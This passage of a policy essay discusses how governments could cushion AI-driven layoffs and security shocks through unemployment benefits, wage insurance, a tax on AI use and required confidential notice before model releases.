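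Help for laid-off workers should also not require proof that AI caused the layoff. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed in 2025 that large companies report AI-related job losses to the Labor Department. That would improve the statistics, but an employer can blame AI to impress investors or avoid mentioning it to protect its reputation. A worker whose job moved abroad needs the same help as one replaced by AI, so job loss should trigger the help whatever its cause, which researchers can study separately.

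The evidence of harm to jobs is weak. On balance, it supports cheap, conditional measures now, especially better benefit systems, occupational triggers and a trial of wage insurance, but not yet large permanent dividends or a special tax on AI use. The case for spending on security is stronger because that shock has already happened. However, money alone would not have been enough in October because there were too few trained people, and a formula that releases money when a trigger is met cannot supply them immediately.

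### When one release decision sets the pace

New technology usually spreads gradually, as employers buy machines and learn to use them. But a developer that hosts its own model can give every customer a more capable version on the same day. If that version can do both a clerk's job and the bookkeeping job the clerk is training for, retraining and wage insurance come under strain at the same time. State unemployment funds could also come under strain, because they work best when states do not all have a bad year together.

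American employers that lay off more workers generally pay higher unemployment insurance taxes, which gives them some reason to avoid layoffs. An AI developer whose customers cut thousands of jobs pays nothing extra, because it did not employ those people. A tax on AI use would recover some of the cost of these layoffs, though it would apply equally to uses that destroy no jobs.

Before a release, the developer knows things that governments do not, including which new work tasks the model can complete, how much it will cost and when it will go on sale. A government could require the developer to report these facts confidentially to its labor and cybersecurity agencies. Even 30 days' notice would let benefit offices add staff and security teams line up responders, though it would be far too little time to retrain workers.

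A developer only partly controls when disruption begins. OpenAI released a rival to Fable 5.2 after eight days, so if one company delays, the disruption may just come from another company's model. The attackers in the autumn did not need the newest models. For security planners, the more important date may be when open-weight models reach the level of GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute thinks could happen in 2027. After that, no company will be able to postpone the attacks, but defenders know roughly when to expect them and can start training responders now.
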